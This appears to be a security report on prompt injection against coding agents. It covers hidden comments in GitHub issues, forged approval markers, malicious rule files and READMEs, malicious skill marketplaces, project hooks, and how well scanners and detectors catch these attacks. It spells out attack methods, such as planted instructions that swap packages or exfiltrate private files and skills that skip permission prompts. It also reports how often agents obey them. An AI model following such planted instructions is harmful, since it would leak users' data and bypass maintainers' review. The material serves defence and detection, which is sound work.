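The test collected only one response per item from each model, so it judged multi-step attacks on their first step alone. The system prompts only approximated those of the real projects, whose own software may add defenses or lack them. The sample was also small. A result of 8 in 43 is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 33%, and 0 in 43 with a rate of up to about 8%. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because eleven of the items were copies of one bait issue.

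### Removing every comment, and what it costs

A filter that removes HTML comments has to parse the text the way GitHub does. Suppose an issue reports a bug in a web page. It contains a visible description, a code block that displays a faulty HTML comment from the page, and a hidden HTML comment at the end. An agent cannot fix the bug without the code block, so the filter should remove only the hidden comment, rather than everything between comment markers.

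Some products already remove hidden text before an agent reads it. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter on its hosted Copilot agent also removes HTML comments from issues and pull request comments. Other companies' agents often read issues through GitHub's MCP server. GitHub (2025) announced that this server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML tags and attributes, and undisplayed text attached to code blocks from issues and pull requests by default. The announcement does not mention HTML comments by name.

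Relying on the documentation alone would be unwise. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes a demonstration, made public in April 2026, in which an instruction in an HTML comment reached Copilot's agent. GitHub may have tightened the filter since then. An organisation can check by putting a harmless word in an HTML comment in a test issue and looking for it in the agent's log. The test is worth repeating for each tool the agent can use to read the issue, because an agent that gets a clean copy from one tool may fetch the raw text with another.

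Removing hidden comments also breaks their benign uses. In 986 of the 1,519 coordination findings, a model reads the marker as an instruction and would no longer receive it. In the other 533, a script reads the marker. Those uses might still work if the filter acts just before the model and the script itself fetches the thread from GitHub. Removal can also affect other projects. If a contributor's tool strips the comments from a pull request form, the contributor's agent won't see that a section is reserved for people.

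Most organisations would probably lose almost nothing by removing hidden comments. The census found coordination markers in 178 projects, and the five largest users accounted for 56% of them, although it surely undercounts markers in comments. An organisation should search its own repositories before turning the filter on. Nakibly and Babo released their detector, ipi-scan, partly for this purpose. If the search finds nothing that an agent needs, removing every hidden comment is the simplest rule and the hardest to get wrong.

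### Filtering by author

For projects that depend on hidden markers, Nakibly and Babo propose removing only the hidden text that outsiders wrote and keeping what the project's own members and bots wrote. GitHub labels each item with an "author association", which records whether the author is an owner, a member, a collaborator with access, a past contributor or none of these. But GitHub lists members who keep their membership private as contributors, so a project may also need a list of trusted accounts.

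By a rough estimate from the census, this rule would have caught 30 of the 43 attacks, 29 from accounts with no association to the project and one from an account that no longer exists. It would have missed the other 13, which came from the repository owner's account and include the eleven bait issues. An agent that visits other people's repositories therefore gains little from trusting their owners, and should have all hidden text removed from what it reads. The rule also checks only which account posted a text, and someone else may have written it, as when the game bot files its players' wishes.

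GitHub has built stricter filters that withhold the whole item, including its visible text. Its MCP server has an optional "lockdown mode" that, in public repositories, passes on only content from people with push access (permission to change the project's files). GitHub also offers graded trust levels for its Agentic Workflows, which run agents in a project's pipeline. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the levels depend on who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it, so rephrasing the text doesn't help an attacker.

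| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Accepted pull requests and changes, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots; everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Items by past and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, except items by blocked users |

A workflow sets a minimum level, and a program outside the model removes anything below it and logs the removal. In public repositories the minimum is "approved" unless the project changes it, according to GitHub's reference page. Private repositories have no minimum by default.

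Withholding whole items also blocks visible instructions, which a filter for hidden comments cannot do. But a triage agent has to read what strangers write, and GitHub's guide lists issue triage and spam detection among the jobs for which a project may switch lockdown mode off. Triage agents were also the most common specific target in the census, so the strict filter is hardest to use on the agents that attackers target most often. The narrower rule suits these agents better. It keeps the outsider's visible report and removes the hidden part, and the agent should have few permissions in case the visible part is malicious.

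Maintainers can also let through a single item from an outsider by adding an agreed label or, if the project has enabled it, a thumbs-up. But maintainers normally judge an issue by its rendered page, so they may approve one that contains a hidden comment they never saw. Hidden text should still be removed from outsiders' items after approval.

Checking a comment's author also fails when someone steals an account. GitHub Next acknowledges that comments from a hijacked maintainer's account would still count as approved. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a November campaign to steal credentials in which 4,837 compromised accounts opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Of those requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account did not own but could write to. The campaign did not depend on prompt injection, but a hidden comment from any of those accounts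 could have passed an author check.

### Forged coordination markers

Anyone who can comment on a public thread can forge a coordination marker, because the markers are plain text. Suppose a project's reviewing agent posts a hidden marker when it approves a change, and a script merges any change whose thread contains that marker. A stranger can copy the marker from the raw text and post it on their own change, and the script will merge that change unless it checks who posted the marker.

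Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers in ten projects that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the programs that read these markers check who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a marker in real use. In the closest case, an attacker hid a note in an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework project, disguising it as an internal message to the triage agent and claiming that somebody had already reviewed the issue. The attacker had invented the note's format. As coordination markers become more common, attackers will very likely try copying a genuine one.

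Removing comments before the model reads them does not protect a script that takes its markers directly from GitHub. The script has to check who wrote each marker and accept only those from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or the status of an automated check. These signals still depend on the security of the accounts that can set them. Help Net Security reports that the attackers in the November campaign forged passing status checks to get around the protection on a project's main files.

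## Plain-language instructions in rule files and READMEs, and classifying them

Removing hidden text does not help against malicious instructions written in visible text. These are hardest to detect in a rule file, because nearly everything there is an instruction.

A rule file might contain an instruction to use a company's own version of a plotting package instead of the public one. The company may have a good reason, such as a security fix that the public version lacks. But an attacker could write the same sentence with the name of a package they control. To tell the two apart, a detector would need information about who owns the package, which isn't in the text.

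Detectors often flag harmless text because it is phrased as a command. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that spread through the notes AI assistants keep between sessions, tested a classifier on 24 harmless notes written as commands, and it flagged all 24. A revised version flagged four. Those four were data-handling checklists, such as a reminder to archive chat logs every week, which closely resembles an order to copy data elsewhere.

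### How the detectors work

The most common type of detector is a fine-tuned text classifier, a small language model trained further on texts labelled benign or malicious. It gives each new text a probability of being malicious, and the scanner flags anything above a threshold, often 0.5. ProtectAI-DeBERTa and Meta's PromptGuard work this way. They need little computing power, but they detect attacks by their resemblance to past ones.

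DataSentinel tests how a text affects a model. It tells the model to repeat a secret key and ignore whatever follows, then appends the file. If the key is missing from the answer, the file has probably diverted the model, and DataSentinel flags it. Ordinary rules could also divert the model, so the test could flag harmless rule files.

PromptArmor prompts a general language model to judge whether text contains a prompt injection. This method can take the meaning of a passage into account, but it takes more compute per file and exposes the judging model to the malicious text.

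PIShield is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. It runs the file through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, takes the numbers that represent the last token at the model's 13th layer, and uses them to predict whether the file contains an attack. Ye and colleagues used a similar technique to measure how models confuse roles.

### Five detectors on 200 rule files

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of all five at Duke University. The researchers collected 100 benign rule files from a public repository and made a malicious copy of each by adding a passage at the top that told the agent to replace a well-known Python package with one the attacker controls.

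| Detector | Type | Malicious files missed, of 100 | Benign files flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | Fine-tuned classifier | 100 | 3 |
| PromptGuard | Fine-tuned classifier | 46 | 5 |
| DataSentinel | Secret key | 49 | 16 |
| PromptArmor, with GPT-5 | Model as judge | 20 | 34 |
| PIShield | Probe | 21 | 11 |

ProtectAI's classifier flagged three files, all of them benign. Each malicious file was a copy of a benign one with an attack added, and the classifier labeled the malicious copies of those three files benign.

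PromptArmor missed the fewest attacks but flagged a third of the benign files. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the instructions that rule files naturally contain. PromptArmor might do better with a newer judge than GPT-5. PIShield missed about as many attacks as PromptArmor and raised a third as many false alarms, which makes it the best of the five for most purposes.

The sample is small, so PIShield's results are compatible with a miss rate of about 14% to 30% and a false positive rate of about 6% to 19%. The sample is also narrow, because all the malicious passages came from one method and had the same kind of goal. The researchers had refined the passages to work on agents, so cruder ones might be easier to catch. But they had not adjusted the passages to evade detectors, which a determined attacker would also try to do.

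### How often agents follow a malicious rule file

Wang and colleagues also gave agents short programming tasks that called for a well-known package, with a malicious rule file in the project. An attack succeeded if the agent's code imported the attacker's package, a harmless stand-in on a local server. The researchers had switched off the agents' requests for confirmation.

| Package to be replaced | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Cursor, automatic model choice | Cursor, Composer 2.5 |
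|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 59% | 98% | 96% |
| NumPy | 31% | 79% | 85% |
| Matplotlib | 41% | 93% | 92% |
| SciPy | 38% | 69% | 81% |
| seaborn | 52% | 81% | 87% |

Claude Code did better, partly by luck. Of 87 NumPy tasks, it used the attacker's package in 27, including three in which it had identified the instruction as an attack in its reasoning. It refused out of suspicion in only 16 and ignored the rule without comment in 11. In the other 33, it wrote the import, found that the package wasn't installed, and went back to NumPy. Those 33 attacks, more than half of the 60 that failed, could have succeeded if the package had already been installed.

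When Wang and colleagues tested different models in the same harness, the models that were better at the programming tasks tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers suggest this is because stronger models follow rule files more faithfully, including malicious ones.

The rates are probably lower in everyday work. In a separate comparison, success averaged 79% on short tasks but only 18.6% on 43 tasks that involved restructuring several files of a real project. Wang and colleagues think the surrounding code dilutes the planted instruction. But the agent loads a rule file in every session, so an attack can succeed in any of them. If tasks were independent, a success rate of 18.6% per task would mean about an 87% chance of at least one success in ten tasks.

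An earlier study, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found similar weaknesses across a wider range of attack goals. It used its own test framework, AIShellJack, to plant 314 different instructions in rule files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Each was meant to make the tool perform an action from a public library of security tests, such as creating a user account or searching for stored passwords. Success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor with its automatic choice of model.

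These rates also apply only if the developer has let the agent run commands without asking for approval. The framework counted a run as a success once the agent issued the target command, whether or not the command finished. In a manually checked sample of successes, the command had run in full in 89.6% of cases.

AIShellJack's results depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude 4 Sonnet followed the planted instruction in 69.1% of cases in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Changing the developer's own request made little difference, with 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeding for each of five versions. Cursor's rates in the Duke test are no lower than in AIShellJack, but the two tests involved different actions, so comparing them doesn't show whether Cursor has improved.

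### READMEs, and the people who review them

READMEs are written mainly for people, but attackers can similarly disguise malicious instructions as setup steps in them. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReadSecBench, a benchmark built from 500 READMEs of real projects in several programming languages. Each README has a clean version and a malicious one, in which a planted setup step sends a private file to an outside server.

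The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The researchers counted a success only if the agent sent the private data. They ran each comparison on three random samples of 200 READMEs and averaged the results.

Direct commands worked most often, about 84% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. The agent more often refused or skipped steps that the README presented as suggestions. Appeals to teamwork or company policy had success rates in between. A filter that looks for a commanding tone would therefore miss many successful attacks, and would also flag ordinary setup steps.

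Help Net Security reports that the attack succeeded in about 91% of tests when the instruction was two links away from the README, and less often when it was farther away. Kao and colleagues suggest that agents follow at most one level of links. This would block instructions in deeper files, but not those in the README or the pages it links to directly, where the attack also usually worked.

The results differed more clearly by the attacker's goal. Uploading the file succeeded in six of seven trials when the instruction was in the README, in all seven when it was one or two links away, and in three of seven when it was four or five links away. Emailing the file succeeded in at most two of seven trials at any distance. Seven trials are too few to establish that a link helps the attacker, but the gap between uploading and emailing is large. The researchers think the model had learned to treat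 email as risky but didn't apply the same caution to uploads.

Putting the planted instruction on a linked page also made it harder to detect. Kao and colleagues asked GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 whether READMEs were safe. Both models flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained the instruction, but GPT-4o flagged only 30% of those that linked to it, and o3 only 10%. Neither flagged any benign README. The prompt simply asked for a yes or no answer with reasons. A more careful prompt might catch more, but a model can't assess a linked page it hasn't read, so a scanner needs to fetch and check the pages an agent would open.

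Scanners that look for particular content were of little use. One that bans program code flagged 90% of the malicious READMEs and 90% of the benign ones, because READMEs are supposed to contain code.

People did no better when Kao and colleagues asked 15 participants to review three READMEs each and mark sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. Nobody identified a planted instruction in any of the 45 reviews. In 24 reviews, participants made no comment on the planted text, and in 18 they criticised only its grammar or style. In the other three, they expressed vague unease without pointing to the instruction.

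The researchers deliberately did not mention security, so this result is about ordinary reading. The participants came from a single European university, most had technical backgrounds, and none were recruited as security specialists. People looking for an attack might well find more, and Kao and colleagues leave that test to future work. Still, most reviewers of a documentation change are probably also reading for clarity. A project that relies on human review should ask its reviewers to check, for each step that runs a command, installs a package or sends data, who controls the code or the destination.

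### Why most alarms are false

PIShield's 79% recall and 11% false positive rate look tolerable on a test set in which half the files are malicious, but real attacks are far rarer. At those rates, a scan of 100,000 rule files, of which one in 1,000 is malicious, would catch about 79 of the 100 malicious files and wrongly flag about 11,000 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the collection | 100 | 99,900 |
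| Flagged | 79 | 10,989 |
| Not flagged | 21 | 88,911 |

The scan produces 11,068 alarms, of which about one in 140 is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 922 hours and still leave 21 malicious files in the collection.

In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

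When *p* is tiny, the false positive rate *f* matters far more than the recall *r*. Perfect recall would add only 21 real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one benign file in 1,265.

The rate of one malicious file in 1,000 is an assumption, because Nakibly and Babo's census did not cover rule files. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the same scan flags about eight malicious files along with 11,000 false alarms.

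Better detectors would help a lot. *SkillGate* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 1.13% for a detector built specifically for skills. At that rate and the same recall, the scan would raise 1,129 false alarms, or about 14 for each correct alarm. A platform with paid reviewers could review that many.

### Choosing a detector

A detector's published scores poorly predict how well it will do on a different kind of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, re-tested 15 detectors, mostly on tool outputs returned to an agent. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign items, then measured recall.

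PIGuard, a fine-tuned classifier, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. It caught only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a simulation of agents at work. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. A Horizon-Labs detector trained on text from agents caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA.

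The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of text. In Liu's test, the larger PromptGuard 2 model, at its default threshold, wrongly flagged 0.1% of 7,504 passages from READMEs, emails and web pages. In the Duke test, PromptGuard 2 flagged 5 of 100 benign rule files. This gap is consistent with rule files being unusually hard to classify, but the Duke sample is small and rule files may be longer than Liu's passages. Two older detectors flagged every passage from a benign README, and Liu left them out of the comparison.

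An organisation should therefore test a detector on its own rule files before relying on it. This takes more files than many teams have, because even if the detector raises no false alarms, a team needs about 300 benign files to be reasonably confident that the false positive rate is below 1%.

### Attackers who adapt

The tests so far used fixed sets of malicious text, but a real attacker can study a detector and revise the text until it passes. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 studies and concluded that attackers who adapt succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defenses. They also reported that most defenses stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks.

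Maloyan and Namiot did not run their own experiments to confirm this. They credit their detector figures to *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), but two of the four figures that can be compared do not match those in that paper.

| Detector | Attack success rate in the review | Attack success rate in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 93% | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | 91% | Over 90% |
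| PIGuard | 89% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 78% | Over 90% |

The review also gives the number of defenses it examined as 18 in one place and 12 in another. Its individual figures are therefore unreliable, but its main conclusion is supported by the original study, in which Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses and none withstood attackers who adapted to it. They also got past DataSentinel in every case they tried. In a competition with more than 500 participants, hundreds more attacks got past detectors.

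These conditions favored the attacker. The automated attacks on the classifiers had access to the detector's score after each attempt, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. An attacker who plants a rule file in a public collection usually gets no feedback from the victim's scanner. But several of these detectors are free to download, so a patient attacker can test against them privately. Keeping the choice of detector secret may slow such an attacker, but relying on it would be unwise.

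### Triage or gate

A detector can be used as a gate, which accepts or rejects files automatically, or for triage, to set the order in which a person reviews them. The argument for a gate is that it checks every file, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block some unsophisticated attacks. But at PIShield's error rates, a gate would reject about one legitimate rule file in nine and let through about one malicious file in five, even before attackers adapt. Developers who have to work around it every week will soon ask for an exemption. They may also assume that any file that passes is safe.

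With triage, a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading. At PIShield's rate, a team that changes its rule files ten times a month would see about one false alarm a month, which is manageable. The team could read all ten changes, and probably should, since the detector will miss some attacks. An alarm would then be a reason to ask a second person or contact the author. Reviewers of a collection of 100,000 files would have to start with the highest scores and accept that they won't reach the rest.

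Automatic blocking works better when it relies on facts that a program can check without judging intent. The attack in the Duke test works only if the agent installs an unfamiliar package, no matter how the attacker words the instruction. If the agent can install packages only from an approved list, the installation fails. In 33 of Claude Code's 87 NumPy tasks, the attack failed in a similar way by accident, because the package was missing.

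## Malicious agent skills, and scanning packages before installation

A list of approved packages limits what an agent can install while it works, but a skill can include its own scripts as well as instructions. Many developers get skills from public marketplaces. A scanner has to check each skill's text and code together.

### What a skill contains and how it arrives

Claude Code and several other agents share an open format for skills. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires each skill folder to contain a SKILL.md file, which gives the skill's name and description, followed by its instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads these only when it needs them, so a malicious line in a reference document may not reach the model until well into a task.

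Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* lists several ways for a skill to reach Claude Code. A developer can install one for all their projects, an organisation can distribute one to its staff, and a plugin can include some. A repository can also carry skills in its `.claude/skills/` folder, so a developer who clones it gets them without visiting a marketplace. A project's skill replaces a built-in skill with the same name, such as Claude Code's code review skill.

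A skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking, until the user sends their next message. Anthropic's documentation shows how to use this to run a bundled script without a permission prompt. This is convenient in a trusted skill, but in a malicious one it removes a chance for the user to notice something wrong. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged into.

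A script that reads an access token and sends it to an outside server may be logging in normally if the skill publishes articles on that server, but it is probably stealing the token if the skill formats tables. Only the skill's description distinguishes the two cases. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of skills that leak credentials, in which 76.3% of the cases required analyzing the text and the program logic together.

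### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is the public marketplace for its skills. In early February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub were malicious. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent for the audit and validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

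These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, automatic updaters and, under misspelt names, ClawHub's own program. Their documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed another program to install first, which stole passwords and other data. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the skills often looked clean because the malware was stored elsewhere. A scanner that checked only the bundled scripts could have passed them.

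Two of the other six skills contained a backdoor inside otherwise working search code, so reading their instructions would not have revealed it. Another looked like a weather tool but sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700, so their share had fallen from about 12% to 8%. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* gives a separate count of at least 1,184. These counts cover listings and don't show how many people installed the malicious skills.

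ClawHub was an easy target because anyone could upload a skill by default (The Hacker News, 2026). It responded by adding a way to report skills, and later automatic scanning by VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal first looks up the package's digital fingerprint. If there is no earlier analysis, a Gemini model reviews the whole package, starting from SKILL.md. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day. OpenClaw warned that malicious instructions in natural language will not match a virus signature.

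### What the scanners read

Static rules examine a package's files without running them. A simple rule looks for a pattern, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately starts it. More elaborate rules trace data through the code to see whether a secret read in one place could be sent out in another. Rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they can also flag legitimate installers, which download and start programs too.

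A model-based scanner puts the skill's readable files into a prompt and has a language model judge whether the skill is malicious. The model can compare a script with the skill's stated purpose, which pattern matching can't do. But it has to read the attacker's text, as it does when PromptArmor checks rule files. Hybrid scanners combine rules with a model. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners, of which five used only static rules, three were hybrids and one used only a model.

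Speed is one reason to combine static rules with model review. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports that static rules scan more than 100 skills per second, while a model reviews about one. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026. At those speeds, scanning them all would take about 11 minutes with rules and 18 hours with a model. *SkillsMetric* proposes automatically blocking the skills with the highest scores and passing only the doubtful ones, about 2%, to a model, which cuts model use roughly fiftyfold. But a malicious skill that the rules rate as clean never reaches the model.

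### High scores on familiar collections

Researchers often test a detector on skills from the same collections they used to train it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Malicious SkillBench*. They built a benchmark of 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, with 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign. They removed duplicates and 34 skills that had been labelled both malicious and benign.

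They then trained three simple detectors on the text of the skills' main instruction files. The best one counts the words in a file, gives more weight to rare words, and learns which words distinguish malicious skills from benign ones. On a random fifth of the benchmark, it had a false positive rate of 9.4% and a macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for misses and false alarms in both classes, of 0.932.

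The detector still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills in three collections it had not seen in training, but it flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.665. A random split puts skills from the same collection in both the training set and the test set, so a detector can do well by learning each collection's style. Several collections contain only malicious skills, which makes style a strong clue to the label. Near-copies explain little of the drop, because keeping similar malicious skills on the same side of the split lowered the score only to 0.916.

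The detector seems to have treated unfamiliar benign skills as malicious. An organisation's own skills would be just as unfamiliar to the detector, so the organisation should expect a result closer to the second.

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran three off-the-shelf scanners on the same unseen collections, which held 839 malicious and 545 benign skills.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
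|---|---|---|
| Word counts, trained on the other collections | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify, offline | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's scanner, local rules | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |

SkillFortify flagged benign skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so in this test a flag was mild evidence that a skill was benign. The other two flagged very few skills.

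The test put the scanners at a disadvantage because they received only the main instruction file, without the scripts that some of their rules are meant to inspect, and because an alert from Cisco's scanner counted only if it was rated high or critical. The rates also depend heavily on which collections were held out. Most of the malicious skills came from one research dataset, SkillHarm, and 455 of the 545 benign skills came from another.

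Malicious skills are rarer on a real marketplace than in the benchmark, so false alarms would be a bigger problem there, as they are with rule files. One of the benchmark's sources has records of 98,380 skills and supplied only 157 malicious ones.

### Cisco's scanner with and without a language model

Truong-Le and colleagues gave scanners the whole package. They chose the alarm thresholds on a set of 560 skills, then tested the scanners on a separate set of 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

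| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's rules for software packages | 26 | 17 |
| YARA, general malware signatures | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco's scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |

Cisco's scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills in this test and 2.5% in the other. The two tests used different skills and set-ups. Here, the scanner could read the scripts, and a single alert of any severity was enough to flag a skill. That low threshold also explains some of the 33 false alarms.

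Adding a language model made the results worse, with five more misses and seven more false alarms. The model was Qwen3 8B, a small model that can run on a single machine, so a stronger one might well do better. The two rows also use different decision rules, because Truong-Le and colleagues used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe when the model was switched on. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will eliminate the false alarms.

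Counting alerts doesn't help identify malicious skills either. YARA raised an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one. Legitimate skills often download dependencies, read credentials and call outside services, and a long one may do all of this many times.

### Three scanners on one marketplace

ClawHub displays results from three scanners: one based on a language model, one that uses static rules, and VirusTotal. Xiong and Zhang report that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 listings that all three had covered by June 2026. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. A company that blocked every skill that any scanner flagged would lose 39% of these listings, compared with 0.7% if it blocked only those that all three flagged.

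To find out which scanner was right, two annotators with security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled disagreements by discussion. They flagged any skill that raised a definite concern a person should review, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious.

| Scanner | Caught, of skills people flagged | Flagged, of skills people cleared |
|---|---|---|
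| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| Static rules | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

People flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from only 276 listings whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March, so these rates may not hold for the rest of ClawHub.

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. OpenClaw published results for 67,453 skills, this time with SkillSpector as one of the three scanners. SkillSpector, which flags risky abilities as well as hidden instructions, flagged 49% of the skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware and flagged 8%. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14.

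That comparison favours VirusTotal to some extent. The final judge is a Codex agent that is given all three scanners' results, so its verdict isn't independent of them. It also labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, more than a third of the marketplace, and users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears so often.

Users can rarely rely on each other's feedback to judge a skill. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the listings they could analyse, 85% contained signs of privileged abilities, most often running shell commands or using the network.

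### Running a skill in isolation

Ji and colleagues found that most static scanners miss most malicious skills that an attacker has rewritten to evade them. But a skill that steals a password still has to read the password and send it somewhere, and a test run can record both actions.

Truong-Le and colleagues built a detector that combines such a run with static rules:

1. A set of 58,674 rules marks suspicious patterns in the files.
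2. Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill with dummy inputs in a container, an isolated environment on the test machine, for up to five minutes. Its instructions are to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped. Other programs log the processes, network traffic and changes to files.
3. A larger model than the one in the Cisco test, Qwen3.5 122B, weighs the skill's content against the evidence from the first two steps and gives a verdict.

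They then repeated the verdict with some of the evidence left out, on the same 140 skills.

| Evidence given to the judge | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 54 | 21 |
| Content and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Content and test run | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The test run gave the largest improvement, with nine more malicious skills caught and 16 fewer false alarms. Rule matches alone made the judge label too few skills malicious, but they helped once it also had the log of the run. The full system caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner did when that scanner also used a model, and it raised 5 false alarms to Cisco's 40. Some of that gap may be due to the full system's much larger judge. All four rows of the table used the same judge, so its size doesn't affect the comparison between them.

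With so few skills, the results are compatible with a recall of about 76% to 91% and a false positive rate of about 4% to 18%. Each skill ran only once, and the agent might behave differently on another run. Most of the benign skills came from a curated list that nobody had checked independently, so a few may be mislabelled.

In one false alarm, the system flagged a research tool that sends an access key to the service it uses and is installed by downloading a script and running it immediately. The system's report described the installation step as benign and recorded no malware during the run, but its verdict was malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100. A person reading the report would probably have noticed the contradiction.

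Ji and colleagues also built a detector that test-runs skills and tracks sensitive data as it passes between files, programs, the network and the agent's prompt. It caught 97% of attacks in a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, with a 2% false positive rate, and caught 87% of a set of real malicious skills. Rewriting the skills made little difference to its results.

A skill that steals credentials may do nothing unusual if there are none to steal. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a test environment with decoy credentials, private files and services that suit the skill's stated purpose. It runs each task twice from the same starting point, once with the skill and once without. An action counts against the skill only if it was completed, did not occur in the run without the skill, and goes beyond what the skill is supposed to do. The second run matters because agents sometimes read files or contact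 servers even without the skill.

A skill may be malicious even if a test run shows no harmful behaviour. The skill may cause harm only with a particular input, date or account, the run may end too early, or the agent in the test may refuse a malicious instruction that another agent would follow. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) therefore records such runs as inconclusive, and never treats a failure to reproduce suspicious behaviour as evidence that a skill is benign. An organisation that uses test runs should do the same, and have someone read the skill whenever a run is inconclusive.

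Test runs are also slow. In Truong-Le and colleagues' system, a run can take five minutes and the judge takes a further 109 seconds in the median case, on a cluster of eight graphics processors. At that pace, one such set-up would need about 300 days to check every skill that was on ClawHub in June, but a team installing ten skills could test them in little more than an hour. Even a team that trusts a marketplace's scans has time to run its own test on the few skills it uses, in a disposable environment with no real credentials.

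The result applies only to the version tested. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. A team therefore needs to pin the version it approved and test each update before installing it.

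## Project settings that start programs, and auditing them

A developer usually chooses to install a skill, but project settings come with the cloned repository, and some of them start a program without involving the model. Such a setting may consist of a program's name and a few arguments, so a text detector has little text to analyze.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, tested how much the success of a hook attack depends on the model. They built two kinds of hook for each of 50 attack goals and ran them in Claude Code with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model. Hooks that ran the harmful command themselves succeeded in 46 cases. Hooks that only passed malicious text to the model, and so worked only if the model acted on it, succeeded in 28. In 12 of the second group's 22 failures the hook never fired, so the model could have stopped at most ten attacks.

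### Three flaws in Claude Code's project settings

Claude Code reads a project's settings from `.claude/settings.json`, a file kept in the repository so that a team shares one configuration. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore change what the tool does on a colleague's machine. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws of this kind that they found and reported to Anthropic in 2025.

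Researchers first tested a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. The trust prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected to be asked again before the hook ran, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the folder. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

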